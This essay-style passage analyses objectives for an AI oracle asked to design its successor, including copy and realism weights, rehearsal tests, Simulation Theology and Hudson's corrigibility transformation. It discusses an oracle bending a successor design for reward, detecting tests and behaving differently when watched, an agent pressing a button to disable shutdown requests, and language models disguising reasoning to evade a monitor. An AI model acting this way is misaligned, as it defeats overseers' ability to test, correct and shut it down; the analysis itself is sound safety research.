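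A condition on the far future is compatible with the barrier if nothing the oracle does can affect whether the condition holds. The lifetime of the universe probably qualifies, but human flourishing does not. If the oracle's reward counts only in futures where people flourish, the oracle has a stake in what happens after its episode, because the successor it designs can affect whether they do. The oracle would then prefer a bent design that earns 0.7 to an honest one that earns 0.8 if the bent design makes the condition more than a seventh likelier to hold. If the bent design earns 0.79, a relative increase of 1.3 per cent is enough. The bent successor may also have ways to satisfy the condition that no person would call flourishing.

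The realism weight can also make the oracle's work worse when no simulator is involved. Suppose the oracle is 90 per cent sure that a newly discovered physical effect is real. A successor that runs on chips using the effect would get a reward of 1 if the effect is real and 0 if it isn't, while a conventional successor would get 0.6 either way. The new chips are better, with an expected reward of 0.9. But if worlds with the new effect have a realism weight of 0.01 and other worlds have a weight of 1, the oracle values the new chips at 0.009 and the conventional ones at about 0.065, so it recommends the conventional ones.

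A described button avoids this distortion, but, like a copy weight of zero, it makes simulated tests less informative.

### Tests in which the oracle has nothing at stake

Before asking for a real successor, the company would probably want to rehearse with an invented request and simulated staff. Suppose the oracle gives simulated copies of itself no weight. If it can't tell that this is a rehearsal, it submits the design that would be best if it were the original, and the company learns something about its real behaviour. If it recognises the rehearsal, every design is worth 0 to it, so it has no reason to behave as it would in real use. An honest design might therefore mean that the oracle is honest, or that it recognised the rehearsal, had no preference and happened to submit that one.

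Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are getting better at detecting evaluations and changing their behaviour in response, which already makes tests of ordinary models hard to interpret. But an ordinary reward-seeking oracle that isn't sure whether a request is real has a reason to be careful. Suppose the likely reward from a successor makes the bent design worth 0.95 in real use, while a test would detect the bend and score it 0. The honest design earns 0.8 either way. This oracle stays honest if it thinks there is more than a 16 per cent chance that the request is a test. With a copy weight of zero, the simulated test doesn't count, so the oracle compares 0.95 with 0.8 and bends the design, however likely a test is.

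The designers could make an exception for the company's own tests, but they would have to describe those tests well enough to exclude a simulator's imitation of them, which is as hard as describing the real button. The company could also test the oracle on real requests small enough for the company to undo any damage. These requests would have real consequences, but an oracle that designs a spam filter honestly may not be honest when designing a successor that can reward it.

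Other proposals, including Matolcsi's offer of planets, use an AI's doubts about its world to restrain it. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, suggests teaching an AI a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which our universe is a simulation for training human beings. Whoever runs the simulation would have no reason to continue it if people stopped developing, so an AI that harmed people would risk ending its own existence. Habdank compares this to research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave less antisocially if they believe a god is always watching. He presents the worldview as a hypothesis to test, not as a claim about reality.

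A company can't easily combine this worldview with a copy weight of zero, because an AI with that weight loses nothing when a simulation ends. An oracle that cares about only one episode would also be hard to frighten this way, since it may get its reward before anyone ends the simulation. The worldview is risky for an AI that accepts it, because the AI's good behaviour depends on what it thinks the simulator wants. If it came to believe that a future AI was running copies of its episode, the same fear would push it towards the bent design. Indifference to simulations therefore looks like the better choice for the successor request.

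### Installing the objective in a trained model

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have shown how to give any of these five objectives to a system trained like today's language models. The closest experiments concern shutdown and correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) starts with an AI that moves around a grid towards a target. On the way, it crosses a square that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the AI ignores the requests. If the designers forbid that, it makes a detour to press the button, and if they reward shutting down, it goes back to trigger more requests.

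Hudson's solution lets the AI refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to make the detour. Whether or not the AI refuses, its reward for each move is the value it would expect from that move if it refused. It also gets a small bonus for accepting. It therefore heads straight for the target and shuts down when asked. Hudson trained AIs this way in grid worlds. With language models, he changed only the prompt, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

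A company could try something similar with payments, by rewarding each design at the score it would earn if the oracle refused every payment. The bent design would then be worth 0.7 again, as under utility indifference. But the company would still have to define a payment and accurately predict the score without payments.

Hudson proves that his change does not reduce performance, assuming that two AIs that take the same action bring about the same results even if their goals differ. This assumption fails when another agent can read an AI's goals and respond to them. Thorstad (2026) is less optimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, arguing that technical solutions to the problem impose a high "safety tax" on what a model can do, and that researchers should establish how serious the problem is before accepting that tax. The same question applies to acausal trade, where the evidence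 that an oracle would be tempted is weaker.

Other guarantees apply to particular training methods. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Orseau and Armstrong showed how to make some learning algorithms indifferent to interruptions. Their result concerns what those algorithms learn in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a deployed AI will be indifferent.

The counterfactual oracle is the easiest of the five to attempt now, because developers can choose training episodes at random without writing an objective into the model. They still can't be sure that the model will care only about the current episode, and only if it is scored. Commenters on *Counterfactual Oracles* disagreed about how likely training is to produce such a model. One imagined a training method that scrambles a model's parameters whenever it fails. After enough episodes, the remaining model would be one that also arranged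 its future successes. The commenter later agreed that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on the current episode.

Another commenter thought a model might come to care about later episodes anyway, because such a goal could be simpler to learn, especially if its actions in one episode can affect the next. A third replied that most common algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. That is reassuring about what training rewards, but it doesn't tell us how a model would answer a request unlike any in its training, such as a request to design a successor.
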